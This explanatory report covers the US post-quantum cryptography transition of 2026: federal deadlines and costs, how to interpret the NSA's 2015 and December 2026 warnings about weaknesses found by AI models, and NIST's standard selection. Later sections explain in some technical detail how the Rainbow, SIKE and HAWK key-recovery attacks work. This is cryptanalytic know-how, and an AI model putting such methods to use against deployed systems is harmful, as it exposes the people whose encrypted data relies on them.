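On 22 June 2026 the US government shortened its schedule for the systems that agencies class as high-value or high-impact. An executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), requires these systems to use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. These deadlines are four to five years earlier than the 2035 target (The Hacker News, 2026). The order sets no new date for less important systems, and national security systems remain on the NSA's schedule.

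| Timetable | Published | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| US national security memorandum | 2022 | as much as feasible by 2035 |
| CNSA 2.0 | 2022 | new purchases must comply from 2027; software signing and network equipment fully moved by 2030, most other systems by 2033 |
| NIST draft | 2024 | RSA-2048 deprecated after 2030; all quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms disallowed after 2035 |
| UK roadmap | 2025 | plan by 2028, highest priorities by 2031, everything by 2035 |
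| EU roadmap | 2025 | start by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by 2030, as much of the rest as feasible by 2035 |
| US executive order | 2026 | most important systems: key exchange by 2030, signatures by 2031 |

Willrich (2026) reports in *White House Releases Executive Orders on Quantum Computing* that the second order signed that day is meant to speed up American quantum computing. The government is therefore helping to build quantum computers while also wanting its agencies to be ready for them.

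Three days later the White House budget office told agencies to migrate in phases and submit plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). In October NIST published a roadmap to help organizations write such plans (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). The basic work of finding the old cryptography is still at an early stage. The order gives the government's cybersecurity agency until March 2027 to describe what should go in a "cryptographic bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the cryptography inside a product.

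The order also directs procurement officials to propose a rule requiring federal contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. The proposal is due later in December 2026. The order gives nobody a right to sue if an agency misses a deadline, and it applies only as far as Congress funds it.

Some companies have chosen earlier dates. In March 2026, Google set a target of 2029, and the following month Cloudflare set the same target for its own services, including signatures. Microsoft plans to offer post-quantum options to early adopters by 2029 and finish its transition by 2033. These firms write much of their own software and can update it remotely, which a hospital or a power company usually cannot do.

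The deadlines for SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA moved later because users weren't ready, but the US post-quantum deadline has moved earlier, and in December 2026 officials asked organizations to go faster still. It is uncertain whether the new dates will hold, since the main ones are still years away. The 2030 deadline is a little over six years after the standards were published, which is about as long as agencies had to replace DES with AES. Replacing DES affected only one kind of component, and users had already worried about DES for more than 20 years.

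### What it will cost

In July 2024 the White House estimated that moving the federal government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, in 2024 dollars. The estimate excludes national security systems, and the White House described it as highly uncertain. Spread evenly over 11 years, it comes to about $650 million a year, less than 1% of what the federal government spends on information technology.

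For comparison, Y2K repairs cost the federal government more than $8 billion, or about $15 billion in 2024 dollars, although that total includes the military. The Commerce Department estimated that they cost the whole country around $100 billion, roughly twelve times the federal share. At the same ratio, the post-quantum transition would cost about $85 billion nationwide. This estimate is crude, because many businesses will get the new cryptography through routine software updates at little extra cost.

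The $7.1 billion estimate was also based on a 2035 finish. Much of the expense is replacing equipment that cannot run the new algorithms. An agency that can wait until a device wears out pays little extra for post-quantum cryptography in the next one, but one with a 2030 deadline may have to scrap the device early. The June order directs officials to look for savings through shared purchasing and joint training, but includes no new cost estimate.

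## How should outsiders read the NSA's warnings of 2015 and 2026?

The NSA has twice urged organizations to move toward post-quantum cryptography without fully explaining why. Outsiders can follow most of its advice because public evidence alone supports it, but they can infer much less from the wording about what the agency secretly knows. In 2015 the NSA abruptly turned away from elliptic curves, which it had promoted for years, and nobody outside the agency has established why. The discovery that prompted the December 2026 warning became public within days. Two AI companies had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but neither they nor the government would name the algorithms.

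### The NSA changes its mind about elliptic curves

The NSA breaks codes as well as recommending them, so cryptographers tend to look for a hidden motive in its advice. For about twenty years that advice favored elliptic curves. At a standards meeting in December 1995, supporters of RSA were arguing that curves were untested. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, recount that the NSA's representative left to make a phone call and came back with permission to say that the agency considered curves secure enough for every US government agency. The committee approved the standards. (Neal Koblitz is one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, so he is not a neutral witness.)

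In 2003 the NSA paid $25 million to license 26 patents on elliptic-curve cryptography. Two years later it urged industry to "move from first generation public key algorithms and on to elliptic curves", in a paper that Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes (2008) quote. It also published Suite B, a list of algorithms for protecting government secrets, which at first left out RSA. Suite B used the curve P-256 for Secret information and the larger P-384 for Top Secret. Agencies were slow to switch, and in 2010 the NSA let them use 2048-bit RSA for Secret in the meantime.

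In August 2015 the NSA told anyone who had not yet moved to Suite B to avoid "making a significant expenditure" on doing so and to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. The first standards for such algorithms were still nine years away. When companies asked what this meant, the agency issued a revised version that described elliptic curves as "not the long term solution many once hoped" they would be. It still recommended curves for the time being, with an extra layer of AES for secrets that had to last. Its list no longer included P-256, but it kept P-384 and allowed RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits.

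### Had the NSA broken something?

The NSA gave progress in quantum computing as the reason for its 2015 warning, so some people suspected that it knew of a secret machine. Koblitz and Menezes thought this unlikely, because documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency's work on a quantum computer was part of a $79.7 million program, a very small share of its budget. If the NSA had expected itself or a rival to have a working machine soon, it would have spent far more. Eleven years after the warning, there is still no public sign of such a machine, which also counts against the idea.

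An attack using ordinary computers would fit the new list better. The fastest known general method for breaking a well-chosen curve with n points takes about √n steps, or 2¹²⁸ for P-256. If the NSA had found a method that took only the cube root of n, breaking P-256 would take about 2⁸⁵ steps and breaking P-384 would take 2¹²⁸. Breaking RSA-3072 also takes about 2¹²⁸ steps by known methods, so the options left on the list would have been about equally strong. Without a secret attack, the list is odd because it allowed that level of security for RSA but no longer for curves.

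Bernstein and Tanja Lange had published a cube-root method in 2013, but it was impractical because it first needed a computation of n^(2/3) steps, about 2¹⁷¹ for P-256. Koblitz and Menezes thought it conceivable that the NSA had found a version without that initial computation, or feared that one existed. The agency had set a precedent in 1995 when, without giving a reason, it changed a hash function it had proposed two years earlier. About a decade later, outside researchers found fast attacks on the original that did not work on the revised version, SHA-1.

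They still doubted that the NSA could break curves. The leaked documents contained no sign that it was ahead of academics, who had looked for a general shortcut for three decades without finding one. They also argued that the agency would not recommend a system it knew to be weak, since other countries would eventually find the weakness and attack American users. That argument is good for the years when the NSA was promoting curves, but much weaker if the agency discovered a problem shortly before 2015, because it would then have moved its users away from them. A milder explanation is that the agency expected faster hardware and small improvements in attacks to make P-256 breakable over several decades.

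Other people suspected the particular curves, which NSA mathematicians had generated around 1997. The mathematicians derived each curve from a seed using SHA-1, so they could not pick a weak curve and then find a seed to match. But they could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Suppose that only the NSA knew how to break one in every 2⁴⁰ apparently good curves. About one curve in 2⁸ looks good, so the search would have taken around 2⁴⁸ seeds. There would then be some 2²⁰⁹ weak curves of this size, however, and outsiders would have had to overlook all of them for 18 years. Bernstein and Lange pointed out a more efficient search that needs a family of only 2⁶¹ weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes conceded that they had overstated the difficulty, but estimated that this search would take at least 2⁸⁶ bit operations, almost certainly too many for 1997. The NSA did plant a back door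 in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator based on curves, but that back door relied on a number that only the agency knew.

Perhaps the NSA could break RSA instead, and wanted people to keep using it. Koblitz and Menezes found this somewhat more plausible, since factoring methods had improved greatly while attacks on well-chosen curves had not. But the list also covered classified American systems, so the agency would have had to steer its own users quietly toward P-384 and away from an option it had officially approved. Koblitz and Menezes also considered whether the NSA wanted to rush the world into post-quantum standards that it could break, but rejected this because Russian and Chinese cryptographers could find the same flaws.

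### Budgets, rivals and reputation

An NSA official gave a company a more mundane explanation. Some government agencies with small security budgets had put off the move to elliptic curves, and if they paid for it now, they might have no money left for the post-quantum move later. This explains the phrase about expenditure. Koblitz and Menezes objected that the agency had addressed the advice to everyone, and that a company's budget in 2015 has nothing to do with its budget fifteen years later. They feared that companies would use the statement as an excuse to do nothing. They may have been right about the effect, but the NSA could have given the public poor advice while thinking mainly of its own users.

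Koblitz and Menezes dismissed the possibility of careless wording, because committees at the NSA go over such statements sentence by sentence. But they also reported that the agency did not consult NIST or warn its big contractors, and that the statement surprised researchers in the agency's own defensive branch. With so little consultation, careless wording could easily survive. Koblitz and Menezes instead took the lack of consultation as a sign of a political decision. After the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal, people would have distrusted anything the NSA said about curves, and post-quantum cryptography let the agency start over.

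Two other theories have less support. One is that the NSA wanted to goad Russia and China into wasting money on quantum computers, as the arms race had drained the Soviet Union, but nobody has produced evidence of this. The other is that the agency expected RSA-3072 to outlast elliptic curves against a quantum computer because its keys are longer. RSA-3072 probably would last longer, but not by enough to affect planning, because anyone who could build a machine that breaks P-384 could soon build one that breaks RSA-3072 by spending more.

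The budget and reputation theories require the fewest assumptions, and both could be true. Neither explains why the NSA dropped P-256 but kept RSA-3072, and that choice is still the best reason to suspect that the agency had a mathematical concern.

### What the public learned in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited recent discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government, as well as the existing concern about quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the advisory told operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, move to TLS 1.3 and deal with equipment they cannot update. The agency's existing deadline for new purchases was 30 days away. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician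 who works on cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a calmer joint statement. They said the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but were not "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies backed the advice. British officials then confirmed an undisclosed discovery and "no immediate threat", according to an article in The Register quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The officials did not shorten their own timetable.

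On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said they were the companies that had reported the weaknesses. The table lists what they and the governments had made public by then.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | researchers at each company, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What kind are they? | flaws in the underlying mathematics, which have always existed |
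| Which algorithms do they affect? | withheld, except that NIST's post-quantum standards are safe from them |
| Did both companies find the same thing? | not stated |
| How much would an attack cost? | withheld |
| Would it need a quantum computer? | not stated |
| When did they find them? | "in recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| How did they find them? | withheld |

The companies added that these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers Anthropic published on 30 November, which many readers had assumed caused the alarm.

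Both companies are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and their most critical systems will move sooner. This is about two years ahead of the 2029 target that Google and Cloudflare chose. The faster schedule is better evidence that the findings are serious than any official description of them, because these companies know what they found and are acting on it. The date is less useful as a model for organizations with more old equipment to replace.

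### Which algorithms?

Valsorda relied mainly on one passage in the advisory to infer that the weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves. The passage tells operators to look for algorithms outside the NSA's approved lists, such as Ed25519 signatures and all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521. Valsorda noticed that these examples cover P-256 and the curve behind X25519 but not RSA. For root certificates, the advisory recommends P-384 or 3072-bit RSA, and allows 2048-bit RSA where old systems need it. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in hardware, and the agencies mentioned none.

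Ryan Hurst, an engineer who has worked on migrations of this kind, trusts Valsorda's judgment but concludes less from the same passage. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) points out that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA-3072, so the advisory would probably have listed them with or without a new attack. P-256 had been off the NSA's list since 2015, which supports his point. He suspects the NSA is in a hurry because AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly its systems change. Federal agencies were required to adopt DNSSEC, which protects internet addresses against forgery, by December 2009, and NIST can still find federal domains without it. A public advisory also helps officials writing hardware contracts insist on equipment they can update.

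Hurst is right that the list proves little. The exception for 2048-bit RSA is more informative. P-256 is stronger by the usual measure, with 128 bits of security to 2048-bit RSA's 112, yet the passage contains no similar exception for it. Even this has an innocent explanation, because many old root certificates use 2048-bit RSA and the NSA may have had no choice.

Other evidence supports Valsorda's view. Schneier, in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. But he warned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than it should be, even if nobody can exploit the weakness. For example, the cube-root attack that people imagined in 2015 would make P-256 about 7 trillion times easier to break, but a million processors each doing a billion steps a second would still need about 1,500 years.

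The reports about RSA are more reassuring. According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. Bellovin inferred from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA that AI had made no progress on factoring. That goes too far, because AI agents helped to find more efficient attacks on 1024-bit keys in November, but the NSA's acceptance probably does rule out a breakthrough against much longer keys. But Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Prince later retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

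256-bit curves are probably affected and RSA-2048 probably is not, but the case against the curves depends heavily on one unnamed source. Valsorda and Hurst agree that anyone whose traffic must stay secret should add ML-KEM now. Their disagreement matters more for signatures, because an organization that cannot yet use ML-DSA has to decide whether to replace its P-256 certificates with P-384 or RSA-3072. If its software already supports those options, switching is a low-effort precaution even if Valsorda turns out to be wrong.

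### Does 2026 explain 2015?

If he is right, the curve that the NSA dropped without explanation in 2015 has a weakness that AI models found eleven years later. Koblitz and Menezes had taken academics' long failure to find a weakness as a reason to think that the NSA had not found one either. That argument now looks weaker, because the weakness already existed in 2015.

But the way the problem was found also makes an earlier discovery less likely. Mathematicians had studied these curves for about forty years, and it took unreleased AI models to find the problem. The NSA would have had to leave American companies and civilian agencies using P-256 for eleven years after learning that it was weak. And a cautious agency would have dropped the smaller of its two curves even without knowing of a weakness. The Record reported that British officials, whom the US had briefed, called the discovery new,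 although they might say that even if the NSA had known about the problem for years.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. He notes that the Snowden documents revealed very little about codebreaking, which the agency guards more closely than almost anything else. Koblitz and Menezes had treated the lack of any mention of a secret attack in those documents as evidence that the NSA didn't have one. This is weak evidence if the leaked files would have left out such an attack anyway. The events of 2026 make it somewhat more likely that the NSA had a mathematical worry about P-256 in 2015, but they do not make that the most likely explanation.

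Organizations that took the 2015 advice and kept using RSA may now be better off than those that moved to P-256, though nobody could have known this from the reasons the NSA gave.

### Should the companies and the government have said more?

The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for Google's quantum circuits, which no existing machine can run. If the new attacks work on ordinary computers, a published method could help attackers at once. An early warning lets defenders start migrating before that happens, and they don't need to know the method to install ML-KEM.

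They do need to know what to replace first, and Soghoian complains that they can't learn this from the official advice. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, published one short statement that named no algorithms, and did not link to it from its home page. NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, but seemed to be addressing only Anthropic's published work on lattices. The companies cleared up that point two days later. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details have agreed to keep them secret, which leaves everyone else to piece together hints from blogs and social media. He fears that a rushed upgrade will take down important systems. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the transition a strategic priority, not an emergency.

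The Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous discovery, but she objects to slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026). She argues that people can trust cryptography because it has survived open attempts to break it, and that adversaries will make the same discoveries whether or not American laboratories stop looking. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument does not depend on that interest. Schneier makes a similar point about OpenAI, which reportedly told its researchers to stop working on breaking cryptography. He expects this to help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up.

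Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser to defend testing their models. In the same statement, they promise safeguards that will prevent those models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards would probably also hinder university cryptographers from using a model to test a standard. The companies and the government would then do most of the testing with the strongest tools, and outsiders would have to trust the results they reported.

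Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to have a say when the government decides whether to keep a weakness secret. The government has a procedure for making such decisions about software flaws, but he thinks it is biased toward secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

A compromise would be to name the affected algorithms and say roughly what resources an attack would need, while keeping the method secret. Naming the algorithms would tell attackers where to look, but by 3 December Valsorda's and Schneier's blogs had already named P-256 as the likely target. Attackers therefore had a good guess, while a company's security staff could hardly justify replacing thousands of certificates because of a guess. It is easy to defend withholding the method but harder to defend withholding the names, unless the guess is wrong or the name alone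 would reveal the method.

NIST may soon have to reveal more, because it has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms. If that timetable sets an earlier deadline for P-256 than for RSA-2048, outsiders will have a much better idea of what the models found.

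## How did NIST choose the new standards?

In 2016, NIST asked cryptographers for designs, published the submissions, and gave everyone years to try to break them. Of 82 submissions, three had become finished standards by August 2024. Many of the others were broken, some late in the process. In 2022, researchers broke two schemes that NIST had not standardized: Rainbow, which had survived two rounds of selection, and SIKE, which had survived three. In 2026, an AI model found a serious weakness in HAWK, which was still a candidate in a follow-up contest for signatures.

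### A contest that NIST would not call a competition

NIST had chosen AES, and later the hash function SHA-3, through open contests with one winner each. In December 2016 it opened a similar contest for post-quantum schemes. Each team had until 30 November 2017 to submit a full specification, working code and an estimate of the computing resources the best known attacks would need. NIST put the submissions online, and anyone could post an attack to a public mailing list. NIST gave the most weight to security, followed by size and speed, and then practical matters such as how easily a programmer could make mistakes when implementing the scheme.

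NIST said its selection process was not a competition, although most people call it one. In the AES competition, the candidates all did the same job in broadly similar ways, so NIST could rank them. The post-quantum candidates relied on unrelated mathematical problems, some of them only a few years old, and NIST doubted that it could always show that one was better than another. It also wanted to choose several algorithms, because key exchange and signatures need different ones, web servers and smart cards can handle keys and signatures of different sizes, and a backup would be needed if someone broke one family of schemes.

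The teams needed a common measure of strength. Nobody knows how fast a quantum computer will run or what resources each operation will need, so NIST defined five levels by comparison with algorithms it already trusted. A scheme meets level 1 if every attack on it takes at least as many computing resources as finding an AES-128 key.

| Level | At least as hard as | NIST's estimate for an ordinary computer, in logic gates | Standards at this level |
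|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finding an AES-128 key | 2¹⁴³ | ML-KEM-512 |
| 2 | finding a SHA-256 collision | 2¹⁴⁶ | ML-DSA-44 |
| 3 | finding an AES-192 key | 2²⁰⁷ | ML-KEM-768, ML-DSA-65 |
| 4 | finding a SHA-384 collision | 2²¹⁰ | none |
| 5 | finding an AES-256 key | 2²⁷² | ML-KEM-1024, ML-DSA-87 |

Level 2 is more demanding than level 1, even though they look almost the same in this table, because quantum computers speed up key searches more than collision searches. The computation needed to attack a lattice is much harder to estimate in the same units, and NIST's figures for ML-KEM led to a dispute.

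### From 82 submissions to three standards

NIST accepted 69 of the 82 submissions as complete. Researchers published attacks within days, and five teams soon withdrew. In January 2019 NIST kept 26 candidates for a second round, and in July 2020 it kept 15. Seven of these were finalists, which NIST thought could be ready for standardization after one more round. The other eight were alternates that needed longer study or suited narrower uses.

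Five of the seven finalists used structured lattices. In July 2022 NIST chose three of those five: Kyber for key exchange, and Dilithium and Falcon for signatures. Kyber, NTRU and Saber had been hard to tell apart on security, and NIST kept NTRU in reserve in case the owners of patents that might cover Kyber did not sign licenses by the end of the year. NIST's fourth choice was SPHINCS+, a hash-based alternate candidate, so that there would still be a signature standard if a breakthrough defeated the lattice schemes.

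NIST had no backup for its key-exchange scheme, so it sent four more schemes into a fourth round. *Post-quantum cryptography* lists them as BIKE, Classic McEliece, HQC and SIKE. Meanwhile, NIST published standards for three of its four original choices on 13 August 2024. NIST (2024) encouraged system administrators to start switching as soon as possible.

In March 2025 NIST picked HQC as the backup to ML-KEM. BIKE, its closest rival and also code-based, had smaller keys and ciphertexts. But decryption occasionally fails in both schemes, and an attacker who can cause enough failures may be able to work out the private key. NIST had more confidence in the estimate of HQC's failure rate. NIST left out Classic McEliece, the oldest and most conservative design, because it expected few people to use such large keys. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), however, added Classic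 McEliece to one of its encryption standards in July 2026, according to *Post-Quantum's Algorithm* (2026), a press release from a company that helped develop the scheme.

| Standard | Submitted as | Use | Relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM (FIPS 203) | Kyber | key exchange | structured lattices | final, August 2024 |
| ML-DSA (FIPS 204) | Dilithium | signatures | structured lattices | final, August 2024 |
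| SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) | SPHINCS+ | signatures | hash functions | final, August 2024 |
| FN-DSA (FIPS 206) | Falcon | signatures | structured lattices | chosen in 2022, no public draft by mid-2026 |
| HQC | HQC | key exchange | codes | chosen in 2025, unfinished |

Both unfinished standards are late. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that NIST planned to issue a draft HQC standard in early 2026 and the final version in 2027. In the week of the NSA's December warning, Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) pointed out that agencies were being told to quickly adopt two main standards from the same mathematical family while the backup for key exchange was unfinished.

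FN-DSA's signatures are about a quarter the size of ML-DSA's, which would help with web certificates. But signing normally uses floating-point arithmetic, which different processors may round differently, and mishandling those differences can expose the private key. In *FIPS 206 Status Update*, a 2025 NIST talk, Perlner discussed this problem and described the draft standard as "basically written, awaiting approval". NIST had still not released it in mid-2026, when the editors of an internet guide to post-quantum cryptography agreed on a note saying so, as RFC Editor's *AUTH48* records.

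### Rainbow, broken in a weekend

Rainbow was the only one of the three signature finalists that did not use lattices. Its signatures were 66 bytes, though its public keys were about 150 kilobytes. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt had published it in 2005 as a more compact version of a scheme from the 1990s called Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, or UOV.

UOV divides the unknowns in its equations into two kinds, "vinegar" and "oil", and never multiplies two oil unknowns together. If the equation is v² + v × o = 15, a signer who sets the vinegar unknown v to 3 gets 9 + 3 × o = 15 and can easily find that o = 2. A real key has dozens of equations, and the public version scrambles the unknowns so that nobody else can tell the oil from the vinegar. Rainbow stacks two of these systems and feeds the solution of the first into the second, which makes keys and signatures smaller.

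In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research, showed that Rainbow's stacked layers help an attacker recover the secret key. Rainbow's smallest version had 64 public equations in 96 unknowns, with 16 possible values for each number. The second layer hides a 32-dimensional set of special inputs that make all the public equations equal zero, and finding one of them is enough to recover the rest of the key. Beullens picked a random input and used the public equations to derive a linear map from it. The map sends every special input into a 32-dimensional part of its output, while ordinary inputs can land anywhere in the full 64 dimensions. Because the special inputs and the part they land in both have 32 dimensions, the map sends a nonzero special input to zero for about one in 16 random picks.

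When that happens, one of the special inputs satisfies 64 linear equations that the attacker can write down. These reduce the 96 unknowns to 32, and the 64 public equations are then enough to find them. If there is no solution, the attacker tries another random input. Recovering a key from Rainbow's second-round version took an average of 53 hours on a laptop, and Beullens called the paper *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. The third-round keys were slightly larger, but still too small to be secure.

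The weakness had been in the design for 17 years. Other researchers had attacked Rainbow repeatedly, but they mostly worked with the equations as its designers had written them. In 2020 Beullens described the scheme in terms of its hidden spaces instead, which led to a first, weaker attack and then to this one. The later attack does not work on UOV, which has only one layer.

### SIKE, broken in an hour

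SIKE had the smallest keys of any key-exchange candidate, at 330 bytes in the smallest version. Each side takes a secret walk through a vast network of elliptic curves, moving from one curve to the next by a map called an isogeny, and publishes the curve where it ends up. Nobody knows a fast way to find a long walk from only its starting and ending curves.

But SIKE published more than the ends of each walk. Each side also had to reveal where its walk sends certain agreed points, so that both could arrive at the same secret. David Jao and Luca De Feo built this into the original design in 2011. Cryptographers knew that the extra points might help an attacker, and from 2017 they used them to break some unusual variants, but those attacks did not work on the version in SIKE.

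On 30 July 2022, 25 days after NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack on it. In the smallest version of SIKE, one side's walk has 137 steps with about three choices at each, so there are about 10⁶⁵ possible walks. Castryck and Decru guess the beginning of the walk and combine the guess with the extra points to build a map between two-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that the result splits into two ordinary elliptic curves if the guess is right, which almost never happens with a wrong guess. The attacker can therefore check the walk a little at a time, with at most a few hundred checks in total.

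The program took about an hour on a single processor core. Breaking the largest version of the scheme, which was supposed to be as strong as AES-256, took less than a day, so longer keys could not make it secure. Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could solve a scaled-down version, and the attack solved it in about six minutes.

The extra points had been public for 11 years and Kani's theorem for 25, but few people knew both subjects well enough to connect them. Finding a walk from only its two ends still looks hard. SQIsign, the isogeny signature scheme still under consideration, does not publish the extra points, and its designers have since used Kani's theorem to make it faster.

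### HAWK, weakened by an AI model

After Rainbow was broken, all of NIST's remaining signature choices used lattices or hash functions. In September 2022, NIST asked for more signature schemes, preferably small ones based on other problems. It accepted 40 in 2023 and cut them to 14 in October 2024. In its May report, NIST (2026) kept nine for a third round. That round should last about two years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026).

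HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine. It uses the simplest grid, the points with whole-number coordinates. In the smaller proposed version, the grid has 1,024 dimensions. The public key describes the grid by the lengths of a set of slanted directions and the angles between them. The private key relates those directions to the original axes, and anyone who can find the axes can sign.

Writing out every length and angle would make the keys enormous, so HAWK builds its grid from a number system whose elements look like polynomials. A short list of coefficients can then describe hundreds of dimensions at once. The HAWK team says this added structure helped turn an earlier theoretical framework into a practical scheme. The structure also adds symmetries, one of which replaces x with −x, so that 3 + 2x + 5x² becomes 3 − 2x + 5x².

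*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis) shows how to use this symmetry to recover the private key. An attacker doesn't know the private key B or its mirror image B′, but the matrix V = B⁻¹B′, which measures how they differ, satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The solutions form a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors. Once the attacker has V, recovering a working private key is no harder than finding V.

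For the smaller proposed version, HAWK-512, the most demanding step shrinks from a search in 452 dimensions to one in 257. The estimated number of operations needed for the attack falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about 4 trillion. That is still far too many to carry out, but it is well below the 2¹⁴³ benchmark for level 1. On HAWK-256, a test version with deliberately small keys, Straznickas and Weis recovered private keys within a few hours on one server.

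The attack reduces the work needed to break HAWK-1024, designed for level 5, from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², which is enough for level 2 but not for level 3. HAWK-1024's public key and signature together take 3,661 bytes, compared with 3,732 for ML-DSA-44, already a standard at level 2. With HAWK's size advantage almost gone, the team, which had known about the attack since June, withdrew the scheme on 29 July 2026. That was about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026).

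The main ideas came from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the work at 60 hours and about $100,000. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organizing the work. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

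Human cryptographers had come close to finding the attack. Léo Ducas published the search method it uses in 2023, and in 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles showed that finding an unexpected symmetry in a HAWK key would reduce the computation needed to recover the key. Ducas and Pulles helped design HAWK. Chevignard and Mureau (2025) worked on the same problem in other number systems, where it is sometimes easy, and noted that their result did not threaten HAWK. In its May report, NIST had asked for more study of the problem in HAWK's own number system. Yet according to Straznickas and Weis, every earlier attack of this kind had used a different symmetry, complex conjugation. The symmetry that the new attack uses had gone unnoticed for about four years, through two rounds of review.

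The attack seems to affect only HAWK. It does not carry over to Falcon, and *Beyond LWE* (2026) notes that the attack exploits HAWK's algebraic structure without solving the general lattice problem behind the scheme.

### Did the process work, or was it lucky?

Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, sees the withdrawal as good news because the evaluation worked as intended. Wetmore writes for Entrust, which sells security products, but this view is fair in HAWK's case because the third round had only just begun, NIST had identified the open question, and nobody was using the scheme.

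It fits SIKE less well. NIST had been cautious, holding SIKE back for further study in 2020 and again in 2022. But the schedule did not make it likely that someone would apply a theorem from 1997 to break it before the fourth round ended in March 2025. Google and Cloudflare had also tried SIKE on real browser connections in 2019. They ran it alongside X25519, so the attack did not expose that traffic, but anyone who recorded the connections now needs to break only X25519.

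Rainbow, a finalist, was the closest call. The attack came about four months before NIST announced its choices. NIST already had doubts about Rainbow because its keys were large and Beullens's first attack had weakened it in 2020. If the second attack had come a year later, NIST would probably still have rejected Rainbow, but without knowing that a laptop could break it, and any company that liked its tiny signatures could have gone on using it.

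Two years after NIST narrowed the field to 15 schemes in July 2020, three of them had been broken, including GeMSS, a multivariate signature scheme like Rainbow. That is a high failure rate for designs that had already passed two rounds of expert review. The four schemes NIST chose in 2022 have held up since then, which suggests that its judgment helped. But the oldest finished standards are only two years old, and Rainbow lasted 17 years before it was broken. NIST's process is good at removing weak schemes, but it cannot prove that the remaining ones are secure.

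Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK were all unusually compact, and each attack exploited the feature that made the scheme small or practical. None of the attacks solved the plainer mathematical problem underlying the scheme. The same concern applies to the structured lattices in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, although cryptographers have studied their structure for longer.

It applies even more to the eight signature schemes still under consideration. Four belong to the UOV family, and three of those, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA, add structure to shrink UOV's keys, as Rainbow did. In February 2026, *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Le, 2026) reported an attack that weakened 8 of SNOVA's 11 proposed versions, but NIST advanced the scheme anyway. Plain UOV and FAEST, which relies on AES, are safer choices, but UOV has large keys and FAEST has large signatures.

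If a model can find in 60 hours a weakness in HAWK that specialists missed for years, surviving human review is weaker evidence of security than it was. But searching all eight remaining candidates the same way would cost about $800,000, which is little compared with the cost of replacing a broken standard. Checking the results may be harder than getting them. Recovering a HAWK key shows that the attack works, but Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to confirm the model's other main result, a faster attack on a weakened form of AES. Anthropic has begun auditing other schemes, and its audits would help NIST most if it also published the ones that found nothing.

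## Was the NIST selection open enough to be trusted?

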